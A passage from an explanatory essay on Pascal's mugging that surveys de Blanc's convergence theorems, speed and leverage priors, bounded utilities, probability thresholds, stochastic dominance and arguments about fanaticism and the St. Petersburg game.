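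De Blanc turns the programs that set these records into hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed. For any untried input, it runs the record-setting program and returns an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's result. In Pascal's case, such a hypothesis might be that if he pays, an unseen benefactor will run program number x and deliver as many happy days as it prints. The description of the benefactor has a fixed length, so only the program's number changes.

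Because this translation is mechanical, a computable function limits how improbable the hypotheses can become. Let L(j) be the largest reciprocal of the probability limits for hypotheses built from the first j programs. L is computable, so B(j) is at least L(j) for infinitely many j. In each of those cases there is a hypothesis with a probability of at least 1/L(j) and a utility of at least B(j) in size, and

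1/L(j) × B(j) ≥ 1.

A sum can't converge if infinitely many of its terms are at least 1 in size, so the expected utility of k is undefined or infinite. Since a bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum, de Blanc concludes that under his conditions a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Pascal's expected-utility sum fails to converge for every action he hasn't tried, including refusing, so he can't compare paying with refusing. This is worse for him than losing the money, and it happens even if nobody makes him an offer, because his hypotheses already include the benefactors.

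### Which assumptions do the work

A LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, shows how much depends on the range of hypotheses. Its author gave hypothesis number i a probability of 3/4ⁱ and a payoff of at most 2ⁱ utils. The expected utility can then be no more than

3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3,

although the utility function has no upper limit.

Commenters replied that the author wasn't free to pick the hypotheses. One of them took the fourth hypothesis and changed its values for every input that the agent hadn't tried. The result is still computable and fits the data, so under de Blanc's conditions, it must also have a positive probability. The author eventually accepted this. To escape the theorem in this way, Pascal would have to assign zero probability to hypotheses merely because they seem silly, such as one participant's example that the laws of physics hold at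 all times except on October 21, 2011.

The other important assumption is the computable lower limit. One commenter thought this assumption made the theorem easy to overstate, because it requires an algorithm to calculate how probable a hypothesis would be without first determining whether the hypothesis's program ever produces an answer.

Another commenter proposed a prior that breaks this condition. It gives program n a weight of 2⁻ⁿ divided by the utility the program leads to, so the program contributes only 2⁻ⁿ to the expected utility. The proposal works mathematically, though others objected that the formula has no value if the program never halts. That only shows that the weights can't be computed, which is also true of Solomonoff's prior. If Pascal is choosing between paying and refusing, he can leave out the programs that give no answer and divide the weight of each remaining program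 by the larger of the absolute values of its two utilities, or by 1 if both are smaller than 1. After he scales the weights to add up to 1, every remaining hypothesis has a positive probability and both expected utilities are finite.

So de Blanc's theorem proves that no prior can solve the problem if an algorithm can compute a positive lower bound on each hypothesis's probability from its program. It doesn't rule out every solution based on belief alone. The commenter's prior avoids the theorem by using Pascal's utilities to set his probabilities, which invites the old complaint that values are shaping beliefs. It also requires about n times as much evidence to establish a payoff of n utils as to establish an equally simple ordinary claim.

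Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result from a single action to an endless series of actions and perceptions. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that determines every later action from what has happened so far, and its utility depends on the entire sequence of its perceptions. If an algorithm can find sequences with arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If the utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. The result holds after any finite number of observations, so learning doesn't help.

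De Blanc calls the restriction to perceptions perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that a person cares about perceiving his family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the outside world, and whether that agent's expected utility converges depends on its utility function. But this exception doesn't protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who promises him happy days that he would perceive.

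He also mentions an uncomputable utility function, the Kolmogorov complexity K of a sequence, which he says is unbounded but has a finite expected value. This is right for his example prior, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Program i is only about log₂ i bits long, so the weights shrink far faster than the complexities grow. It is wrong for weights of 2⁻ᴷ, because the sum of K × 2⁻ᴷ over all hypotheses is infinite. Under Solomonoff's prior, expected utility therefore diverges even when utility equals only the length of a sequence's shortest description.

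More recent work on such agents doesn't remove the obstacle. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to choose actions that earn it rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to other utility functions and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference to utility. But their agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so every continuous utility function on its infinite histories is bounded. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution, but it changes the agent's preferences instead of its beliefs.

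### A penalty for computing time

Pascal could also assign lower probability to hypotheses that need a lot of computation. Yudkowsky objects that this favours a painted backdrop over real galaxies. In his 2007 post, he also asks whether he should then believe that the universe is a rough simulation of his own mind, since that would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already developed a prior of this kind for other reasons. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* postulates that the total probability of everything the most efficient method can't compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber called the resulting prior the speed prior, and in *The New AI* he describes it as based on the fastest way of describing things instead of the shortest.

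Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a simpler version. A program of b bits that takes t steps to produce its output has a weight of

2⁻ᵇ / t.

The postulate then follows. Each program that takes more than t steps has a weight below 2⁻ᵇ/t. The values of 2⁻ᵇ sum to at most 1, so these programs have a total weight of at most 1/t.

If each happy day takes at least one step to simulate, this is the decline that Pascal needs. A program that delivers n days must run for at least n steps, so it contributes at most n × 2⁻ᵇ/n = 2⁻ᵇ to his expected payoff. Together, all such programs contribute at most 1 util, and much less if describing any real mechanism takes hundreds of bits. Unlike the bare proportional prior, this one also protects Pascal from a mugger who offers to give as much as he can.

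The speed prior's protection depends on how much computing time it takes to produce utility. A computer can print the digits of a googol in about a hundred steps. If Pascal's utility depends on a number in the output, such as the intensity of a single happy day, the speed prior divides the probability by the number of digits rather than the number itself. The mugger can then succeed by promising one extraordinarily good day.

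The severity of the backdrop problem depends on how many steps the backdrop saves and how many extra bits its program needs. Suppose simulating real galaxies takes 10⁸⁰ times as many steps as painting the backdrop. The speed prior then favours the backdrop by 10⁸⁰ to 1, but 266 extra bits of description would cancel that. A program that has to paint convincing galaxies for every telescope might easily be 266 bits longer than the laws of physics. Yudkowsky's worry about quantum physics is harder to answer. The general methods for simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer take exponentially more steps as the number of particles grows. For 10,000 particles this could mean 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, and the prior would favour a faster imitation unless its program was about 10,000 bits longer. Unless he had defined his prior on a quantum computer, Pascal would have to be almost certain that large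 quantum systems don't behave as the theory describes.

Filan and colleagues show that the speed prior predicts well in worlds that take little computation. If a deterministic process produces its data in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data), their predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors. The speed prior is computable, though not in polynomial time, and their method takes doubly exponential time. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The sequences on which the speed prior fails must be slow to compute, so Pascal would be worst at learning that he lives in a world that needs vast computation. The mugger claims to come from such a world, but we may live in one too.

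### Combining the two penalties

Yudkowsky's preferred repair is to use a complexity penalty and a leverage penalty together. The leverage penalty reflects how few people can be in a position to decide the fate of n others, so it divides a hypothesis's probability by n. It isn't enough by itself. If an offer to save n lives has a probability of exactly 1/n, it is worth one life for any n, and the sum over all possible offers is

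1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a negotiation. The mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars and says that one expected life at that price is a good bargain. The victim replies that charities working to prevent human extinction offer better bargains, but asks whether the mugger would save 1/500 as many people for a penny. The mugger agrees. The victim considers this smaller offer 500 times more probable, so the victim pays a penny for one expected life.

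With both penalties, the probability is 2⁻ᴷ/n, where K is the complexity of the whole hypothesis, including the number n. Multiplying by n lives leaves an expected value of 2⁻ᴷ lives. These values sum to at most 1 over all hypotheses because the programs' probabilities do. So the combination converges, as Yudkowsky expected, if none of the shortest programs that define K is the beginning of another. If the mechanism takes 332 bits to describe, every unsupported offer is worth less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lives, however large n is, so it is no longer worth a penny.

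This also explains why de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the repair. The only general way to find out how many people a program will simulate is to run it, and it may never stop. The factor of 1/n therefore removes the computable lower limit on a hypothesis's probability, as does dividing by running time in the speed prior or by utility in the commenter's proposal.

But the combined penalty makes Pascal harder to convince. With the leverage penalty alone, he pays after the sky opens, because the offer is then worth a billion lives. The extra 332 bits reduce this to 10⁻⁹¹ lives, so he keeps his five dollars even with people screaming in the next street. To convince Pascal, the mugger would need a display that had less than about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of occurring if he were lying, and hallucinations are surely more common than that. Yudkowsky would want the agent to reconsider its prior at this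 point, but admits he hasn't fully specified how.

He also wanted to know whether the two penalties could describe a single reality, since probabilities are supposed to correspond to something. His answer starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a multiverse that contains every mathematically possible world. A world whose program has complexity K receives 2⁻ᴷ of what Yudkowsky calls "magical reality fluid" and divides it equally among all the events in its network of causes and effects. In a world with n events, each event gets 2⁻ᴷ/n, which is the combined penalty. The total amount of fluid is finite, even though there is no limit to how large a world can be.

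Quantum mechanics offers a loose precedent. As a quantum state spreads over different outcomes, the total stays the same and each outcome gets a part of it. Yudkowsky thinks the rest of the multiverse might have to work in a similar way. He gave the fluid a silly name to mark how confused he was about it, and he acknowledges that he favors this picture partly because it makes the sums converge. The picture also requires either that every world be finite or that there be a rule for dividing a finite amount of fluid among infinitely many events.

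The picture shows that the two penalties are consistent with each other, but it gives Pascal no independent evidence that reality is divided this way. If he gives a one in a million chance to worlds whose inhabitants don't become less real as their numbers grow, he needs a separate reason to apply the factor of 1/n within those worlds, because the sum diverges again without that factor.

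## Whether to change the utilities or the decision rule instead

Every prior that protects Pascal depends on some reason to expect probabilities to fall as the promised payoff grows, and a small credence that the reason is mistaken can make the mugger's offer attractive again. Pascal might do better to leave his beliefs alone. The value of the offer is a probability multiplied by a utility, so he could limit the utility or adopt a decision rule that doesn't multiply the two.

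### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any such change has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%.

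| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an improvement, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it would give up any sure reward for any positive probability of a large enough finite reward. They call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability in return for a larger reward, no matter how large the reward or how small the drop. If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a reward that makes the next swap attractive, and finitely many swaps bring the probability as low as he likes. About 36,800 swaps are enough to reach Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶. If the theory is also transitive,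 meaning that it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes it reckless. So every theory is reckless, timid or intransitive.

Intransitive preferences don't help Pascal much. If he accepts every swap but prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge him a little to return to the first ticket and then offer the same swaps again.

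The proof is about gambles with known probabilities, so changing the prior can't avoid its conclusion. Someone who maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function is reckless whatever he believes. But his prior can affect which gambles he thinks people are offering him.

### A prior that keeps the gambles away

The Effective Altruism Forum post that compared scaling with the chance of deciding an election calls this a loophole. Its author accepts that we maximise expected utility and that, in ethics at least, helping twice as many people is twice as good. But if any available action had infinite expected utility, we could hardly make decisions. The author concludes that we should adopt a prior that penalises large effects and gives zero probability to our influencing an infinite amount of utility. If this prior describes the world badly, the author thinks we had no hope of deciding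 well anyway.

This looks like choosing beliefs for their consequences. The author argues in defence that we do the same with Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. Someone who started by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of a hundred tosses as equally likely would still give tails an even chance on the next toss. To learn anything, we have to start by favouring simple patterns, and justifying this from experience would be circular.

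A commenter replied that many other assumptions would also make learning possible, such as favouring simple hypotheses with one complicated exception. Usefulness alone doesn't tell us which to choose. The comparison is also weak because someone who favours simplicity can still come to believe in a complicated law after seeing enough evidence, while someone who starts with a probability of zero can't learn that he was wrong. And even if the penalty is false, an agent with bounded utility could still make sensible decisions.

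Another commenter imagined waking up in what seems to be heaven and living there for thousands of years. A person with the author's prior would remain certain that it was going to end. The author answered that madness would be a more likely explanation, and that the prior assigns zero probability only to our having power over infinite utility, not to the universe being infinite. But the commenter also described a future in which people keep settling new regions of space and never find the limit that their physics predicted. These people would not need to doubt their sanity, but with the same prior they would still be certain that what they could achieve was finite.

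The author then said that probabilities only describe how a person bets. The statistician Leonard Savage had derived them from choices. On this view, giving the mugger a probability of zero means only that the author would rather have a prize depend on a coin landing heads a thousand times in a row than on the mugger's honesty. That makes assigning zero less arrogant, but if the zero only records that the author won't pay, it can't be a reason not to pay. As the commenter pointed out, Savage's theory also fits the author's position poorly. Its axioms require an agent to rank every conceivable gamble, including ones with infinite expected utility, and together they imply that utility is bounded.

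A stricter dogmatist could assign zero probability to every uncapped mechanism. This is unnecessary, because an uncapped mechanism does no harm if its reliability falls fast enough. It also isn't sufficient. Even if every mechanism is capped, the expected payoff can still grow without limit if large caps aren't improbable enough. The dogmatist needs a condition on how fast the probabilities fall.

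The author admits that the loophole doesn't help if we know the probabilities, for instance because God has told us. Pascal would then have to change something other than his prior.

### Limiting the utility

The most direct change is to put a limit on how good any outcome can be. If no reward is worth more than B utils, an offer with a delivery probability of q is worth at most q × B. Suppose that Pascal values n happy days at

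U(n) = 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000,000)).

Pascal values 30,000 days, a long lifetime, at about 29,600 utils, so he makes ordinary decisions much as before. But he never values any number of days at more than a million utils. He gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering, so the offer can never be worth more than 10⁻¹⁰ utils to him. He doesn't need a theory of magic, and he can still believe in 10¹⁸ happy days when he sees them.

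The drawback is that Pascal becomes nearly indifferent to further gains close to the limit. Ten million days, or about 27,000 years, are worth 999,955 utils, so no further extension can add more than 45. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on one coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. For Pascal, the extra years are worth less than avoiding the extra second of misery, so he chooses the first bet.

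Another of their arguments applies to every timid theory. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer offers to adjust it so that, when it runs, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the rest. This seems clearly better. He then offers to multiply the larger number by ten again and subtract one more life from the smaller. After 1,000 such adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that won't give up the original machine for this one must reject at least one of the adjustments. If Pascal values lives as he values happy days, he rejects the sixth, which would raise the larger number from 100 million to a billion.

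A bounded utility can also make decisions depend on things the agent can't affect. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, the people of a Utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out forgery. Suppose their utility has the same shape as Pascal's. If the records are true, the world already contains 20 million utils, and one more util counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the records are false, it contains one million, and one more util counts for about 0.37. Even if the chance of forgery is only one in a million, a policy that gives one person one util only if the records are false beats a policy that gives a hundred people one util each only if the records are true.

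The limit can also conflict with the interests of the people affected. A talk at the Australian National University showed that bounded utilities violate the Ex Ante Pareto principle if an outcome's value is its total well-being. Under this principle, a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Suppose a million people can each have one happy day for certain, or let a single coin toss decide whether they all get 2.1 days or none. The toss gives each person a higher expected number of happy days. But if Pascal applies his formula to the total, he values the sure days at about 632,000 utils and the toss at about 439,000, so he chooses the sure days against everyone's interests.

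*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 LessWrong post, appeals to introspection to argue that value has a limit. It reports that when one imagines better and better utopias, the improvements seem to get smaller, as if approaching an optimum. A commenter objected that a limit at a practical figure looks like indifference to scale, while a limit among the up-arrow numbers would in practice be no different from having no limit.

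The commenter's dilemma is real. With a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and a wallet worth 1 util, Pascal's limit can't be above 10¹⁶ utils if he is to keep his wallet. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A limit high enough to value most of those lives fully is far too high to protect Pascal from a promise of 10¹⁸ days.

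Pascal may also be unsure whether his values should have a limit. Beckstead and Thomas apply a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to this doubt. If Pascal maximises expected utility and accepts every preference his moral theories share, his utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If one of those functions has no limit, neither does the sum. Suppose Pascal gives a weight of 0.999 to his bounded utility and 0.001 to an unbounded one. The promise of 10¹⁸ days is then worth a tenth of a util, and a promise of 10²⁰ is worth 10. He could avoid this by following only the theory he finds most credible, but he would then ignore every other theory he takes seriously.

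### Ignoring small probabilities

Someone who thinks a billion lives are a thousand times as valuable as a million can keep that view and ignore very small probabilities instead. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Beckstead and Thomas name Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders. The rule fits the way most people treat the mugger. They don't take the possibility seriously, so they don't calculate how much he has promised. Kosonen (2022) argues that the rule also helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, according to which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one.

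Defenders of the rule need to choose a threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post by Kaj Sotala, suggests that an agent can ignore an event if it would happen less than once, on average, across all the similar deals the agent will face. Someone who meets a mugger every day for eighty years would ignore probabilities below about 1 in 29,000. Taken literally, though, this threshold would let a driver go without a seat belt, because the expected number of fatal crashes in his lifetime is far below one. Sotala considers lowering the limit from one expected event to a thousandth of one, but worries that this brings back a judgment about how bad the event would be.

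*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, compares this rule with about ten others. It points out that many generations might have enough chances for a long shot to succeed, even if one person never will. It also repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that one can divide a risk into pieces of any size. A 1% risk of disaster in a century is a risk of about 1 in 5.3 billion each minute. Someone who ignores risks below one in a billion, and decides one minute at a time whether to take precautions, will never take any against the disaster.

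Outcomes can be divided just as easily. A ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 1/2 covers an enormous number of ways those years could go, each very improbable. If Pascal ignores each one because it is improbable, the ticket is worth nothing to him. Beckstead and Thomas therefore give the defender a better rule, which they call tail discounting. Pascal ranks the possible payoffs from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. He compares options by the expected value of what remains. It no longer matters how finely he describes the ten years, because he adds up the probabilities of all the payoffs above a given level.

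The new rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below it is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one. Above the threshold, Pascal is as exposed as ever. If the threshold is 0.00001, he will give up any sure reward for a 0.000011 probability of some larger one. A mugger who can raise Pascal's credence that far then only has to promise a large enough reward, as before.

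A trader could also exploit him. Kosonen regards one such scheme, the Independence Money Pump, as a difficult challenge for those who ignore small probabilities. It is named after the independence axiom, the principle that mixing each of two options with the same third possibility shouldn't change which is better.

Breaking this axiom can lead someone to make trades that leave him worse off whatever happens. Suppose Pascal ignores probabilities below one in a million. He has a ticket for a lottery with two draws. He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the first draw, and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a billion happy days. His overall chance is 1 in 10 million, so he considers the ticket worthless. He gives up 0.0005 utils to swap it for a ticket that gives one happy day if he survives the first draw. If he does survive, his old ticket now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, which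 he doesn't ignore, so he gives up another 0.0005 utils to swap back. Whether or not he survives the first draw, he ends up with what his original ticket would have given him, minus the utils he gave up.

If Pascal foresees the second swap, he can refuse the first. But then he keeps a ticket he considers worthless, even though he could have got the other one for half of what it seemed to be worth.

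### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's rule, stochastic dominance, gives a threshold of sorts without ignoring any possibility. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three dominates an even chance of saving one life or two. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably choose a dominated option.

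By itself, this rule settles almost no choices between gambles. Pascal is more likely to get at least one happy day if he keeps his wallet, but more likely to get at least two if he pays, so neither option dominates the other. But Tarsney points out that someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know what that total would be without his contribution, and adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one of them dominant.

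Suppose the background total could be any whole number of utils, positive or negative. Zero is the most likely, and each step away from zero lowers the probability by 0.1%. A person can add 1 util for certain or take a chance p of adding v. The sure util lifts the total to a given level only if the background is exactly one short of it. The gamble lifts it there if the gamble pays off and the background is short by any amount up to v. The gamble therefore dominates only if, at every level, p times the chance of being up to v short is at least the chance of being exactly one short. For this background, that means

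p × (1 − 0.999ᵛ) ≥ 0.001.

| Probability of the payoff | Smallest payoff that dominates 1 sure util |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 utils |
| 1 in 100 | 106 utils |
| 1 in 500 | 693 utils |
| 1 in 1,000 or less | None |

For fairly likely payoffs, the rule agrees closely with expected utility. As the probability falls, the gamble needs a larger advantage, and at 1 in 1,000 or below no payoff is large enough, so the person may refuse the mugger. The threshold is lower when the background is more uncertain relative to the sure reward. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, Tarsney has suggested that the threshold might be around one in a billion for practical purposes.

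This is the most attractive of the thresholds, because it follows from a principle that nearly everyone accepts and an uncertainty that people have. But the rule only makes refusal permissible and doesn't make paying a mistake, so a person who gives a mugger everything he owns doesn't break it either.

It also gives little help to someone who cares only about his own life, as Bostrom's Pascal does. His background is the number of happy days he would have had anyway, which can't be less than zero. If he might otherwise have none, a sure extra day guarantees him at least one and a gamble that might fail doesn't, so no such gamble dominates the sure day. The rule would therefore let him turn down a 99% chance of a thousand happy days for one sure day. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* makes a related point about people who care about the difference they themselves make, since the value of the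 rest of the world doesn't count towards that difference.

### Accepting the offer in principle

The remaining possibility is that the expected-utility calculation is right. Philosophers call this view fanaticism, and Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for it by showing how much people have to give up to reject it.

*Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory essay by Petra Kosonen, illustrates one of the arguments with Kepler-186f, a planet some 500 light-years away. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of creating a vast number of happy lives, and another has a 0.001% chance of creating ten. The first is obviously better. Then suppose that in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed, ten happy lives will exist on Kepler-186f whatever anyone on Earth does. Counting both planets, the choice is between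 a 1% chance of the vast number plus ten, and a 1.001% chance of ten.

If events on Kepler-186f shouldn't affect the choice, the first option must still be better. So a large enough reward makes up for the drop from 1.001% to 1%, which is the kind of swap that a timid theory rules out. Repeating the argument for lower and lower probabilities leads to fanaticism. Anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts transitivity must therefore accept that what he should do on Earth can depend on the inhabitants of a planet he can't reach. Wilkinson raises the same objection using events in ancient Egypt. He adds that people who avoid fanaticism must sometimes refuse to rank two options the way they know they would after learning more.

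The argument is strong because enormous rewards appear only in its conclusion. But fanaticism has its own problems. A person who prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to any sure reward must also prefer the same chance of an infinite life, which is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can build a utopia or look for ways to achieve infinite value. If they are fanatics, they devote nearly all their resources to the search, even as they grow more confident that it will fail.

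A fanatic needn't give the mugger his wallet, because he might know of a better long shot. But he would still have to admit that some offer of this kind would be worth everything he owns.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism damage only the less plausible moderate views, and that the others raise problems that fanatics face too. A post called *Why I'm a fanatic* uses a similar point to defend fanaticism, arguing that the paradoxes of infinite value come from the strangeness of infinity and trouble many theories equally. This defense is too generous to fanatics, because bounded utility and tail discounting escape some of the worst paradoxes, including ones in which every possible payoff is finite.

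### Lotteries with known chances

The standard example is the St. Petersburg game. In the usual version, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ utils if that happens on toss n. The probability of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds 1 util to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. An agent with unbounded utility who maximises its expected value would rather have a ticket for the game than any prize the game can pay.

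Such a person therefore can't accept the natural principle that replacing every possible result of a lottery with something better improves the lottery. Replacing each prize of a St. Petersburg ticket with a fresh ticket improves every possible result, since a ticket is better than any prize. The principle then implies that the new lottery is better than the original ticket, but the new lottery is certain to pay out a fresh ticket, which is worth exactly as much as the original.

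Beckstead and Thomas show that this doesn't depend on expected utility. Any reckless person prefers a 1/2 chance of some reward x₁ to a given sure reward, a 1/4 chance of some x₂ to a sure x₁, a 1/8 chance of some x₃ to a sure x₂, and so on. That person then prefers a lottery that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ to any of its own prizes.

Paul Christiano and the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have proved related results about unbounded utilities. A St. Petersburg ticket shows the practical trouble. Suppose Pascal has one and the organiser is about to reveal its prize. Whatever the prize is, Pascal will then give it up, along with 1 util, for a new ticket. He knows beforehand that he will end up with an identical ticket and 1 util less. He could avoid this loss by giving up a smaller amount not to hear the result. Christiano has said that his own doubts began instead when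 he tried to use an unbounded utility to answer questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, and couldn't get coherent answers.

Arguments for fanaticism also face a problem when there are two tickets. *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares the ordinary game with a worse one that always pays 1 util less. In its example, someone plays the same game on Earth and on Kepler-186f. If distant events don't matter, two ordinary tickets should be better than two worse ones.

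But suppose a penny flip determines which of the two worse tickets pays 1 util, and the other pays twice the ordinary prize minus 1. Each still has the right chances, with a 1/2 chance of a prize of 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. Together they pay exactly twice the ordinary prize, which is what two ordinary tickets would pay if the same coin flips determined both. So the two worse tickets together are just as good as the two better ones. If the principle that distant events don't matter covers infinite lotteries, it is therefore inconsistent with stochastic dominance.

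*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the arguments of Beckstead and Thomas and of Wilkinson, which rely on principles like this. The fanatic can restrict the principle to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where the contradiction doesn't arise. The restricted principle still supports fanaticism, but the fanatic has to explain why distant planets start to matter when a lottery has infinitely many prizes.

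*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* presents another difficulty, the philosopher Vann McGee's infinite series of bets on tosses of a fair coin. The first bet gains 3 utils if the first toss is tails and loses 1 if it is heads. The second loses 4 if the first tails comes on toss one and gains 12 if it comes on toss two. The third loses 12 if the first tails comes on toss two and gains 32 if it comes on toss three. The series continues in this pattern, and each bet has an expected gain of 1 util.

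| First tails | Result of the first bet | Result of later bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 − 12 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | +32 − 32 | −1 |

Someone who accepts all the bets is certain to lose 1 util. But nobody has time to accept infinitely many bets, as the post acknowledges. Someone who stops after ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 11,263 utils and otherwise loses 1, so a loss is very likely but not certain.

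McGee's scheme also needs a bookmaker who can pay prizes of any size. A commenter on the post objected that someone with unbounded utility can believe such bookmakers are very unlikely. If vast prizes are improbable enough, the expected utility of every real option is finite.

This is the dogmatist's prior again, and it does what the commenter wanted. Many tosses can show that a coin is fair, but not that the organiser can pay 2ⁿ utils for every n. Pascal can accept games with a limit on the number of tosses. A game that pays nothing after k tosses is worth only k utils, so he only needs to give high limits a low enough probability.

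Updating on evidence can't make the sums infinite again, either. Suppose the absolute value of an option's payoff averages V utils under Pascal's prior. If he then observes something to which he gave a probability of 1 in 1,000, the average can rise to at most 1,000 × V. It stays finite after any observation to which he gave a positive probability.

The same calculation shows a drawback of the prior. Suppose he assigned a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 to the St. Petersburg game being real, with no limit on its prizes. That fraction of an infinite expected payoff is still infinite, so he would have to give up everything he owned for the chance to play. To keep his expected payoff finite, he has to assign a probability of exactly zero. Even if he then watched the organiser pay out every prize for a million years, he would still have to be certain that the prizes had a limit.
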